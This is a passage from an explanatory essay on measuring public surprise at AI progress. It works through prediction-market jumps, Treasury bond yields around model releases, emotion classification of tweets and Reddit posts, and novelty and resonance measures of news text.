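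That comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the Olympiad result was due on a known date. The price was 26% just before the verdict and had to move to nearly 0% or nearly 100% after it, so a big jump was certain and only its direction was in doubt. The surprisal of 1.9 bits is a better measure of how surprised traders were. It is much smaller than the 5.4 bits of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who had three years less evidence, and also smaller than Christiano's 3.6 bits and Yudkowsky's 2.6.

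The size of the jump also shouldn't be read as the size of an advance in capability. Both models scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Had they solved one problem fewer, they would have matched DeepMind's 28 points from 2024, and the price would have collapsed. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) similarly argues that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything they had managed. The market had no contract on methods, but Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's methods made the result more significant. The company had used a general-purpose language model without tools, and he thought those methods would carry over to other kinds of reasoning.

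### Same medal, different contracts

Even the terms of the two men's bet were disputed. Early in 2025, traders argued over whether the bet would be won if o3 solved the 2024 problems, which it might never have seen. Yudkowsky had once written about the capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano had meant a system built before the contest. Christiano ruled that only the 2025 contest would count. The system had to exist before the contest and solve each day's three problems within four and a half hours, with no partial credit. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. He said he would have put the probability at 10% instead of 8% if companies could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year.

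Other markets on the same contest had stricter conditions. Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* counted only models that the public could use, or read about in detail, before the contest began. Its probability was 12% at some point before its September 2025 deadline, and later 6%. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) had nearly the same conditions and settled as no on 29 July, ten days after OpenAI's announcement. A trader objected that a new paper had got gold-level answers out of an existing public model. The question's creator replied that the researchers had given the model hints, and that anyone who already knows the solutions can steer a model towards them. Traders may have put 12% on the narrow question and 79% on the broad one because they expected companies to win gold with models they hadn't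 released.

The real-money markets relied on outside judges. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* used the committee of the IMO Grand Challenge, a contest for AI systems, and XTX Markets, a trading firm. In about April 2025, "yes" cost 30 cents. A trader commenting on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* noticed that real-money sites were at 30% when Manifold, which uses play money, was at 70%, a gap of 2.4 bits. People may be more careful with dollars than with play money, but another trader suggested that the real-money contracts probably required an open-source system. Yudkowsky had noticed that condition in the Grand Challenge's rules in 2021 and had worried that it would make a prediction fail on a technicality. Because the markets differed in both wording and currency, we can't tell from the gap which difference mattered.

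Polymarket's 2025 contract shows that a contract's terms can differ greatly from the achievement it appears to track. It named the Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad, a prize competition, as its sources, and 929 traders generated about $1 million in volume. After AI systems had reached the gold threshold, "yes" was trading at 0.1 cents, according to Struct, a site that tracks trades. An analyst looking only at the price would think AI had failed.

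The following year's contract had the same rules, but its price fell after AI models succeeded. Orrery's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* listed "Yes" at about 78 cents in the spring of 2026, and Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* listed it at 82 cents at another point before the July contest. That month, models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored a perfect 42, and official Olympiad graders checked their answers. The price then dropped to between 15 and 22 cents, a jump of −4.0 to −4.7 bits from 82 cents. Traders doubted that the results met the contract's criteria, because no AI system had formally entered the contest. Manifold's *Perfect score achieved by an AI model in the International Math Olympiad* was at 62% before the contest, and had stayed between 60% and 70% for a year. At 62%, a perfect score has a surprisal of 0.7 bits, so the result was a mild surprise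 on Manifold, while the other contract's price moved as if the models had failed unexpectedly.

### Leaks, insiders and thin trading

An event study assumes that the news arrived when the analyst thinks it did, which is false if the news leaked. The Olympiad market gained 50 points on DeepMind's silver medal in July 2024, but 20 of those points came before DeepMind announced the result. Measuring from the official announcement would have missed two-fifths of the reaction.

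Contracts on product releases are more prone to leaks, because hundreds of people inside a company know its plans. In April 2026, traders on Polymarket bet on whether OpenAI would release GPT-5.5 by the 23rd. *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* (Miller, 2026) reports that the price was 64% a week before and reached 93% after a leak from OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Value the Markets' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5* describes a jump from 61% to 86% on the day before the launch, or 2 bits in log-odds. By the time OpenAI launched the model, the surprisal of the launch was only about 0.1 bits, compared with 0.6 bits at the price a week earlier. Neither figure measures how good GPT-5.5 was, because the contract covered only the release date.

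Some traders may have inside information. In December 2025, a few Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 in total. The Information reported suspicions that the owners of such accounts work at the companies they bet on, and that more companies were extending their insider trading rules to prediction markets. If employees do trade, prices become more accurate and the measured surprise shrinks, even though the public is no less surprised.

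The Olympiad result seems to have been less exposed to this. Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher who said that staff at leading AI companies usually know what the best models can do months before anyone else, but that this result surprised many people even inside OpenAI. The low odds just before OpenAI's post fit the researcher's account. Some people already knew that serious attempts were under way, because companies working with the Olympiad's organisers had met them on 16 July to agree when to announce results.

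Thin markets have the opposite problem, because their prices move without any news. Before OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026, three Manifold markets covered nearly the same event. *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* was at 31%, while *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave 55% to the years 2025 to 2029. *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2035?* was at 50%, lower than 55% even though it allowed five more years.

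If the second and third prices were available on the same day, they offered a guaranteed profit. A trader could have bought "yes" on the 2035 question for 50 and "no" on the years 2025 to 2029 for 45. At least one of the two shares would pay 100, and both would pay if AI first solved a problem between 2030 and 2034. But she might have had to wait until 2035 to collect a few units of play money, so the price gap could last. The market with the 55% price had 46 traders and the one with the 31% price had 173. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026) notes that theory and experience both show that more bettors make markets more accurate. An event study may still be able to use a thin market if it estimates σ from that market's own past prices, because a jump then has to exceed the noise that a few traders normally create.

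In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. The proof came about nine years ahead of that forecast, but we can't calculate the surprise in bits without the probability that forecasters gave to a proof in 2026.

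### Why a falling share price is hard to read

Share markets have far more traders and money than any of these contracts, but their prices answer a different question. In finance theory, the price V of anything that pays an amount Y in the future is

V = E[M × Y]

where E is the expected value and M is the discount factor, which measures how much investors value an extra dollar at that later date compared with one today. M falls when interest rates rise. A share price can therefore change because investors expect different profits (Y), or because they value future money differently (M), and the price alone doesn't show which.

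On Monday 27 January 2025, shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that companies use to train AI systems, fell by about 17%, and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Investors were reacting to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had released a strong reasoning model called R1 a week earlier and had reported training a previous model for under $6 million in computing costs. The sell-off doesn't necessarily mean that investors had become more pessimistic about AI, because the news was that good systems had become cheaper to build.

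Good news about AI capability can lower a chip maker's share price. Suppose investors conclude that better models will raise the total amount of AI work by 5%, but that each unit of work will need 20% less computing power from the chip maker. Its expected sales then fall by 16%, since 1.05 × 0.80 = 0.84. Investors are pleasantly surprised about capability, but their disappointment about profits is larger. In reality, they could also have changed their minds about Chinese competition, American companies' spending on data centres, or whether Nvidia had been overpriced all along.

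The event is also hard to date. R1 came out on 20 January, so a two-day window starting at the release would miss the sell-off. A window starting on 27 January would instead capture the moment when investors started paying attention.

### What bond yields add

A government bond promises a fixed payment, so Y doesn't depend on any company's profits. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, therefore looked at US Treasury bonds, whose price changes mostly reflect M. They reasoned that if investors expect AI to make everyone much richer, or to kill everyone, they have less reason to save. They would then buy fewer bonds, so bond prices would fall and yields, the annual returns that bonds offer, would rise. Greater uncertainty would have the opposite effect, because people save more when the future is less certain.

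Andrews and Farboodi studied bond yields around 30 release dates of major models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. A 20-year bond that makes a single payment at the end rises in price by about 2% when its yield falls by that much.

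Yields usually began to fall before the release. Leakage may explain this, since outside experts often get early access to models. METR, for example, had GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. To catch such early news, Andrews and Farboodi used windows of 15 or 30 trading days on each side of a release. Because many of the windows overlap, they estimated all the releases together:

Δyₜ = Σⱼ αⱼ Nₜ₋ⱼ + εₜ

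Δyₜ is the change in yield on day t, and Nₜ₋ⱼ is the number of releases j trading days earlier (or later, if j is negative). The coefficient αⱼ is the typical change in yield j days after a release, and εₜ is everything else that moved the yield that day. Summing the αⱼ from the start of the window gives the total change.

They then checked whether random dates would produce similar falls by drawing 5,000 sets of fake release dates, with as many dates in each year as in the real data. For the shorter window, the p-value was 0.039 after a correction for testing many kinds of bond, so falls as extreme as the real ones would be rare if releases had no effect. A second test, which kept the release dates but shifted the yields by up to 199 trading days, gave 0.080. For the longer window, the p-values were 0.13 and 0.15. They suggest combining the two windows by doubling the smaller p-value, which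 gives 0.078 for the first test and 0.16 for the second, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

The longer window leaves few ordinary days to compare with releases. Sixteen of the 30 release dates are in 2025, and every trading day that year was within 30 trading days of a release. The longer window also includes other news, such as the DeepSeek sell-off, which came three trading days before Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash. Andrews and Farboodi dropped up to three releases at a time and controlled for economic surprises and market volatility, and yields still fell around the remaining releases.

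Andrews and Farboodi checked whether the Metaculus date for general AI moved around each release, to see what kind of news the release brought. The date moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17, when forecasters thought AI was progressing faster. But yields didn't rise around the other 13. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even these releases may have been mildly good news, because forecasts on other AI questions improved around them.

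The direction of the change is puzzling. In the study's simplest model, the average AI release either lowered investors' expectations of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or lowered the yearly probability they gave to an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. The first version of the study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), emphasised these interpretations, which imply that signs of faster AI progress made investors more pessimistic about growth or less worried about catastrophe.

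Later explanations don't require either. AI profits might go mainly to wealthy people, who save much of their income and buy bonds. Or faster growth might make US government debt safer by raising tax revenue. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* estimates that an extra tenth of a percentage point of productivity growth would lower yields by about 70 basis points if investors fully allowed for it. At that rate, about 0.014 percentage points of extra growth would be enough to lower yields by 10 basis points. The same fall in yields would therefore imply higher expected growth under this explanation but lower expected growth under the simple model.

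Whether a model is open or closed may also matter. Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which customers can use only through the company, and rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download and run. DeepSeek's models are open. If this pattern holds up, bond investors are responding partly to who will control AI and profit from it, and a surprise about that could move yields even when views of what AI can do haven't changed.

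## Surprise words and emotions in posts and news

Share prices and bond yields reflect so much besides AI that researchers have also looked for surprise in posts and news stories, where people say that something amazed them. Far more people write about AI than trade on it, but they rarely give probabilities, so this method measures the surprise they express.

In most studies, researchers collect texts that mention AI, then delete duplicates and posts from automated accounts. They label each text with an emotion and calculate the share that shows surprise. They compare that share before and after an event, as in an event study of prices. They also read a sample of the texts to see how often the labels were right.

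Reading a sample gives two figures. Precision is the share of texts labelled "surprise" that really express it, and recall is the share of surprised texts that the labeller found. Researchers often combine them into an F1 score, 2PR ÷ (P + R), which runs from 0 to 1. With both figures, a researcher can correct the result:

true share ≈ labelled share × precision ÷ recall

If a labeller marks 10% of posts as surprised, with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.8, then it correctly marks 6% of all posts as surprised. Those are 80% of the surprised posts, so the true share is 7.5%.

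The correction can be large. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Models for Persian Sentiment Analysis* (2025), surprise was the hardest emotion for language models to detect in Persian social media posts. DeepSeek's model had a precision of 0.93 but a recall of only 0.37, so its count would be about 40% of the true number of surprised posts. GPT-4o had a recall of 0.69 and an F1 score of 0.74, so its count would be about 86%. If a researcher switched from DeepSeek's model to GPT-4o halfway through a study, measured surprise would more than double even if the true number of surprised posts stayed the same.

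### Three ways to label a sentence

The oldest method is to count words from a list. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that psychologists often use, calculates the percentage of a text's words that belong to each category, such as positive emotion. The sentence "I believe AI will be great for the world" scores 11.1% for positive emotion because one of its nine words ("great") is on that list. Anyone can repeat the count and get the same answer, but the method misses irony, and a simple list of surprise words would count "I'm not surprised" as surprise.

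A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) used 82 raters, who read 58,009 Reddit comments and chose from 27 emotions or "neutral". The words most typical of surprise were "wow", "surprised", "wonder", "shocked" and "omg". The researchers then trained BERT, a language model from Google, to predict the raters' choices. For surprise, its precision was 0.40 and its recall was 0.66.

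They also trained a version with only six broad emotions plus neutral. Its "surprise" category combines surprise with confusion, curiosity and realisation, the other emotions they considered neither clearly positive nor clearly negative. Precision rose to 0.53 and recall to 0.70, but the label now covers much more than surprise in the ordinary sense.

Classifiers also need enough examples of each emotion. The baseline model in *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews* (2026) never predicted surprise, so it would have reported a rate of zero for any set of reviews. Other classifiers wrongly detect surprise. One in *Lotus at SemEval-2025 Task 11* (2025) detected it in the sentence "The lock was a dial-lock."

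The third method is to ask a language model to choose from a list of emotions for a text. Lecourt, Croitoru and Todorov (2025) tried this with GPT-3.5 on the GoEmotions comments in *Only ChatGPT gets me*, and it scored less than half as high as a trained BERT classifier. Some of the gap may come from the question, because their example prompt is about the emotion a text arouses in most readers, whereas the GoEmotions raters had to identify the writer's emotion. Wording also mattered in *Identifying Effective Strategies in Prompt Evolution for Stress and Emotion Prediction* (2026). Adding cue words for surprise, such as "weird" and "amazed", and a hint that sympathetic remarks might express it, lowered a prompt's GoEmotions score from 29.3% to 25.3%.

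The post "Why does ChatGPT think I live in Norway?" matches nothing on a list of surprise words. A classifier whose surprise category includes curiosity and confusion would probably label it surprise, because "why" is among the words most typical of both. A prompted model might label it confusion if asked for the writer's emotion and amusement if asked for the reader's. The post "Wow, it's down again" matches the word list, but a good language model would probably label it annoyance.

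Human labels are also imperfect. For *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger, 2026), people submitted posts they had written about events that triggered a particular emotion, and other people identified the emotion expressed. Readers had an F1 score of 0.58 for joy but only 0.35 for surprise. A trained model scored 0.50 on surprise when given the posts and 0.66 when given the authors' descriptions of the events instead. Posts often leave out what was unexpected. In 14% of the surprise posts, the emotion the author expressed differed from the main one they had felt.

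Surprise can be pleasant or unpleasant, which may make it harder to measure. Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, examined how seven language models represent emotions internally. They found that the clearest split was between positive and negative emotions, with finer distinctions present but less prominent.

### ChatGPT's first ten weeks

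Leiter, Zhang and colleagues (2023) published the first large study of this kind, *ChatGPT*. They collected 334,808 tweets with the hashtag #ChatGPT, posted by 168,111 users in 61 languages between the launch on 30 November 2022 and 9 February 2023. They removed retweets and any account that averaged more than one tweet every two hours. The tweet limit caught only 15 accounts, so slower bots probably remained. They translated the other tweets into English and labelled their emotions with a GoEmotions classifier.

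About 70% of the tweets were classified as neutral, 17.6% as joy and 9.8% as surprise. The other four emotions together made up 2.7%. Over the ten weeks, the share of joy fell and the share of surprise rose.

Those weekly shares were percentages of the tweets with an emotion, not of all tweets, so a fall in joy raises the share of surprise even if people are no more surprised. If surprise stayed at 9.8% of all tweets and the four rarer emotions at a combined 2.7%, while joy fell from 20% to 16%, surprise would rise from 30% to 34% of the emotional tweets. This effect could explain part of the published trend.

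To check the classifier's labels, Leiter and colleagues read 20 tweets for each of three emotions. They agreed with 18 of the 20 joy labels and 19 of the 20 fear labels, but only 12 of the 20 surprise labels. They noticed that the classifier tended to label sentences with question marks as surprise. They used the version with broad categories, which had learned to label curious and confused questions as surprise.

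If 60% of the surprise labels were right and the classifier found 70% of the surprised tweets, the same rate as on Reddit comments, the true share of surprised tweets was about 8.4%. But the 60% comes from a sample of only 20 labels, 12 of them right, so the precision could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. That would put the true share between about 5% and 11%, a range wide enough to hide most changes from week to week.

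Of the 12 correctly labelled tweets, six praised ChatGPT's performance, two complained about things such as inaccurate answers, and four were impressed but worried about misuse. The researchers also sorted all the surprise tweets by tone. They counted 4,942 positive and 4,372 negative tweets before ChatGPT's second update, in January 2023, and 5,065 positive and 5,093 negative tweets after it. A single surprise rate combines amazement that a chatbot can write a rap with amazement that it can't count the words in a sentence, although the first suggests more AI progress than people expected and the second suggests less.

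The study also has no data from before the launch, because nobody could use the hashtag before the product existed. It can show how surprise changed after the launch but not how much surprise the launch caused.

### Journalists before and after the launch

*Journalists, Emotions, and the Introduction of Generative AI Chatbots* (Lewis, Markowitz and Bunquin, 2024) covers 959,380 tweets by 4,071 journalists at 18 large American news organisations, from two months before ChatGPT's launch to two months after. The study measured the tweets with LIWC and compared each journalist's tweets before and after the launch, so that a few prolific writers wouldn't dominate the results.

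After the launch, the journalists used more positive emotion words and had a more positive tone, while the change in negative emotion words was too small to distinguish from chance. LIWC counts words such as "amaze" as positive emotion, and the study has no separate category for surprise, so it cannot distinguish astonished journalists from those who were merely pleased.

The researchers tested other explanations for the increase in positive emotion by adjusting for Twitter's general mood each day, how often Americans searched Google for "chatgpt", and words related to religious holidays, since the second period included Christmas. The increase remained after each adjustment.

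The increase in positive words was only 0.127 percentage points after adjusting for Google searches, or about one extra in every 800 words. With nearly a million tweets, even a change that small is statistically significant.

The main problem is that the researchers collected all of the journalists' tweets, whether or not they mentioned AI. The earlier period included the American midterm elections and Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter, which alarmed many journalists, so their mood could have improved in December for reasons unrelated to AI. Comparing their tweets about AI with their tweets about other subjects would have been a better test.

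### Reddit's reactions to new models

The longest of these studies, *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026), covers several companies. It uses 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit communities, written between October 2022 and December 2025. A language model identified which AI systems each post mentioned and whether its author was positive, neutral or negative about them. The study therefore measures sentiment rather than surprise, since a user who expected a good model and got one would count as positive without being surprised.

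To check the language model's sentiment labels, three people labeled 150 posts. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The model's weighted F1 score against their majority labels was 0.82. It was weakest on positive posts, where about a third of its labels were wrong.

Rahimzadeh and colleagues then compared posts before and after each release, using only those that mentioned a single model. The length of the window depended on how often each company released models, from 25 days on each side for DeepSeek to 131 for xAI. These are the changes for four releases, in percentage points:

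| Release | Days on each side | Change in positive posts | Change in negative posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25 | −8.1 | +16.0 |
| GPT-5 | 46 | −3.5 | +10.3 |
| Claude 4 | 55 | +5.3 | −10.5 |
| Claude 4.1 | 55 | −0.5 | +6.4 |

DeepSeek-R1, which triggered the sell-off in Nvidia's shares, had the worst reception of any release in the study. But many of the complaints were about errors and downtime, because DeepSeek couldn't meet demand, and others were about censorship. Posts comparing R1 with other models were often admiring. The number of posts rose from 119 before the release to 2,253 after it, so most of the later posts probably came from people who hadn't discussed DeepSeek before.

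Users were angry about GPT-5 largely because OpenAI had taken away GPT-4o, which some regarded as a companion and others had built into their work. Claude 4 was received well partly because Anthropic made its coding tool, Claude Code, widely available at the same time. Neither reaction reflects only how capable people thought the new model was.

The theme closest to surprise in the study is "expectation gap", which covers posts about a mismatch between what users expected and what a system could do. It rose by 19.4 points after the release of GPT-4o, the largest increase of any theme in the study. Users had watched OpenAI demonstrate real-time voice and video features and then found that they couldn't use them yet. Even a forecaster who had predicted GPT-4o's abilities perfectly might have shared the complaint, because the gap was between the advertised features and the released product.

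Long windows also dilute brief reactions. If surprise doubles for three days after a release and then returns to normal, the average over 46 days rises by only about 7%. Rahimzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their windows may smooth out such reactions. Daily rates would work better for surprise if there were enough posts each day.

### Counting shock words in the news

No study yet seems to do a good job of counting words such as "stunning" or "shocking" in news coverage of AI across several releases, and the closest attempts measure something else.

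Paluch's (2026) master's thesis, *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, comes closest in design. He registered his hypotheses before the main analysis, collected 14,752 articles from American news outlets and compared the month before with the month after the releases of GPT-1, GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He used LIWC's overall tone score, which doesn't separate surprise from other emotions. Only GPT-3 had a significant effect, and it was negative. His search required the exact phrase "artificial intelligence", so it missed articles that mentioned only ChatGPT or language models. That may have weakened the result for ChatGPT, the release that attracted the most attention.

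*An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) builds an index of anxiety about AI from 1,682 headlines in ten newspapers before and after ChatGPT. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* covers 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025 and tracks their number, sentiment and framing. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) counts the most frequent words in headlines, but to study which topics newspapers chose. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes research that found reporting in three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil was more critical than people had assumed.

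According to News From The States, the researchers Aune and Mackiewicz used News on the Web, a database of more than 20 billion words from 20 countries, to study how journalists humanise AI. Anyone could search the same database for shock words near the names of AI systems.

Research on scientific writing offers a better way to count words. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) uses a rate instead of a raw count and compares AI papers with papers from other fields. In abstracts from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, the number of sensational words per 100 words rose from 1.10 in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024. The rate rose far more slowly in other fields, and the gap widened faster after late 2022, when chatbots that could help write abstracts became available. Some of the extra excitement in recent text may therefore come from chatbots, and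 Rahimzadeh and colleagues couldn't tell which Reddit posts were written with chatbots.

### A rate and a comparison topic

News outlets publish more about AI after a big release, so the number of shock words rises even if journalists' wording doesn't change. If 200 of 4,000 AI articles contain a shock word in the month before a release and 600 of 10,000 do in the month after, the count triples but the rate rises only from 5% to 6%.

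Even that rise may have nothing to do with AI. Perhaps editors wanted livelier writing that month, or it was a slow month for other news. A comparison topic helps to rule this out. It should appear in the same outlets and have its own launches and announcements, but the AI release shouldn't affect it. Spaceflight might do, whereas smartphones would be a poor choice because companies now sell them on their AI features. The researcher calculates

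D = (A after ÷ A before) ÷ (C after ÷ C before)

where A is the rate of shock words in articles about AI and C is the rate in articles about the comparison topic. If 4% of spaceflight articles contained a shock word before the release and 4.6% did after it, D is 1.20 ÷ 1.15, or 1.04. The apparent tripling has become a rise of 4%.

With 5,000 spaceflight articles in each month, the uncertainty around that 4% runs from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 33%. The researcher would need many more articles, or a bigger effect, to conclude anything. The number of articles is still worth reporting separately, since a large increase in coverage shows that editors thought the release mattered.

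### Headlines, promotion and new voices

Headlines should be compared only with other headlines, because they serve a different purpose from the text below them. A rate per article misses that difference. *Stop Clickbait* (2016) lists exaggerated words, slang such as "WOW" and punctuation such as "!?" as features of clickbait headlines. "Wow" is also the word most typical of surprise in GoEmotions, so a word list applied to headlines partly measures competition for readers. In *AnthroScore* (2024), news headlines described AI in more human terms than research abstracts did, even when the abstracts came from papers that the news articles cited.

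Some of the excited language in AI news comes from companies. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, wrote that industry sources tend to lead reporting on AI and that journalists often take their claims at face value. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, found that coverage in three leading American newspapers was mostly cautious, but more positive in articles where only developers or sellers discussed their own AI tools. A word like "groundbreaking" can spread from a press release to many articles even if no reporter was surprised. *Hype or not?* (2025) notes that such words are rarely justified in biomedical research, and that judging whether a word is promotional depends on what the writer intended. Researchers can reduce the problem by counting words in quotations separately and excluding posts from companies' own accounts.

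The people posting about AI also change. Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, studied 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT by 1.6 million users in the two months after its launch. Standard sentiment classifiers did badly in their checks, so they used GPT-4o mini to label each tweet's attitude, with 87% accuracy. The discussion became more critical over time, which they attributed mainly to sceptical people joining it. Users in programming jobs tended to start tweeting about ChatGPT earlier, and users whose jobs required more writing skill joined later and were less positive.

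The surprise rate could rise or fall because new people start posting, much as newcomers to Metaculus can move the crowd's forecast date for general AI. Following only the accounts that posted in both periods would remove the newcomers but also most of the data, since the users Rauchfleisch and colleagues studied wrote only about 2.4 tweets each on average.

### When amazement wears off

A comparison topic can't correct for habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. *Habituation Effect in Social Networks* (2021) notes that the response can recover once the stimulus stops. People also habituate to AI. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), 1,996 people rated chatbots over a month. The appeal of chatbots that sought a personal relationship faded, while ratings of their helpfulness remained stable.

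*"Narco" Emotions* (2015) looked for habituation in tweets written during the Mexican drug war by tracking changes in negative emotion and emotional intensity under prolonged violence. Nobody seems to have done the same for AI, where a jump in ability that drew exclamations for a week in 2022 might draw them for only an afternoon in 2026.

A fall in exclamations can also mean that people are less surprised because they have learned to expect progress. Text alone can't distinguish this from habituation, but recorded forecasts can help. Suppose one release had a surprisal of 4 bits according to earlier forecasts, and the share of posts expressing surprise rose by 8 percentage points, or 2 points per bit. If a later release also had a surprisal of 4 bits but the share rose by only 3 points, habituation is a reasonable explanation. If the later release had a surprisal of 1.5 bits, the same 3-point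 rise would still be 2 points per bit, and the rise would be smaller because people expected more.

The ratio of exclamations to bits is only a rough guide, because the forecasters and the people posting are mostly different people. A second check is whether the ratio recovers after a pause in releases. If habituation is the cause, a release after several quiet months should draw more exclamations per bit than one that comes a week after a rival's.

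## Measuring how far new text departs from old text

Surprise words and emotion labels capture only the surprise that writers express, and writers may express less of it once record AI results become routine. Researchers who study history and science have used measures that compare a text with earlier texts. A news story can score highly on these measures without containing any surprise words.

### Novelty and resonance

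Barron, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Individuals, Institutions, and Innovation in the Debates of the French Revolution*, wanted to know which speeches changed the course of debate in the Revolution's first parliament. They applied a topic model with 100 topics to transcripts of 44,913 speeches from July 1789 to September 1791. A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur together and describes each text as a mix of those groups. One speech might be 60% about taxes, 30% about church property and 10% about everything else.

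The novelty of a speech is its average KL divergence, in bits, from the w speeches before it:

N(j) = (1/w) Σ KL( s(j) ‖ s(j − d) )

Here s(j) is the topic mix of the jth speech, and the sum runs over d from 1 to w. Transience, T(j), is the same average over the next w speeches, with s(j + d) in place of s(j − d). Resonance is the difference between the two:

R(j) = N(j) − T(j)

Suppose AI news has three topics: companies, jobs and mathematics. Each of the last seven articles was 70% about companies, 20% about jobs and 10% about mathematics. A new article on the Olympiad is 20% about companies, 30% about jobs and 50% about mathematics. Its novelty is 0.2 × log₂(0.2 ÷ 0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3 ÷ 0.2) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.1), or about 0.975 bits.

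If the next seven articles have the old mix of topics, the new article's transience is also 0.975 bits and its resonance is zero. If they are instead 30% about companies, 30% about jobs and 40% about mathematics, its transience is 0.04 bits and its resonance is 0.93 bits.

In the French parliament, speeches with high novelty tended to have high resonance, so later speakers took up new patterns of language more than they would have if the debate had not been changing. This held for windows of up to about 100 speeches, or roughly a day, and weakened over longer ones. Robespierre scored high on both measures. The conservative Abbé Maury had low novelty, but later speakers tended to stay on the subjects he had kept under discussion.

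A text can have low resonance because people accepted it quickly, not only because they ignored it. From late 1790, the parliament's committees introduced proposals with high novelty and unusually low resonance, because deputies increasingly accepted them with little discussion. An AI result that everyone accepts at once might also have high novelty and low resonance in the news, since reporters would write it up and move on.

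The measured distance also depends on which earlier texts are used for comparison. *Exploration and Exploitation of Victorian Science in Darwin's Reading Notebooks* (Murdock, Allen and DeDeo, 2015) compares each book Charles Darwin read with the previous one and with the average of everything he had read before. If Darwin had alternated between philosophy and travel books, each book would have been far from the one before but close to the average. The same would happen with a newspaper that alternates between AI lawsuits and AI products, so a researcher should report both comparisons.

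### Danish front pages in the pandemic

*News Information Decoupling* (Nielbo, Baglini and colleagues, 2021) applied these measures to the front pages of four Danish newspapers from December 2019 to June 2020, to see how they respond to a shock like Covid-19. It used windows of one week, and Jensen-Shannon divergence instead of KL divergence. Jensen-Shannon divergence averages how far each of two mixes departs from the midpoint between them, so it is the same in both directions. On that scale, the Olympiad article's novelty would be 0.22 bits instead of 0.975, so novelty values from different studies often can't be compared.

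Before the outbreak, more novel articles had higher resonance, as in the French parliament. After Denmark's first case, on 27 February 2020, novelty fell and resonance rose, because every section of the newspapers turned to the virus. A follow-up by Nielbo, Haestrup and colleagues (2021), in *When no news is bad news*, covered six newspapers and found a clear fall in novelty at all four broadsheets:

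| Newspaper | Novelty before lockdown | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlingske | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Jyllands-Posten | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Kristeligt Dagblad | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Politiken | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

A statistical model estimated the dates of these changes and put the start of the fall between 7 March and the lockdown on 13 March. The two tabloids showed no such pattern. The link between novelty and resonance also seemed to weaken at the broadsheets, but this evidence is less strong because the uncertainty ranges for before and during lockdown overlap at all four.

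A huge shock therefore made the news less novel on average, because each day's front page resembled those of the days before. A shocking AI release could likewise lower average novelty instead of raising it. The first articles about the release should have high novelty and high resonance, but average novelty should then fall if the release takes over the coverage. However, the Danish pattern appeared when one story filled the newspapers for more than three weeks, which AI releases rarely do. Nobody has yet shown that it holds for good news, such as a Moon landing.

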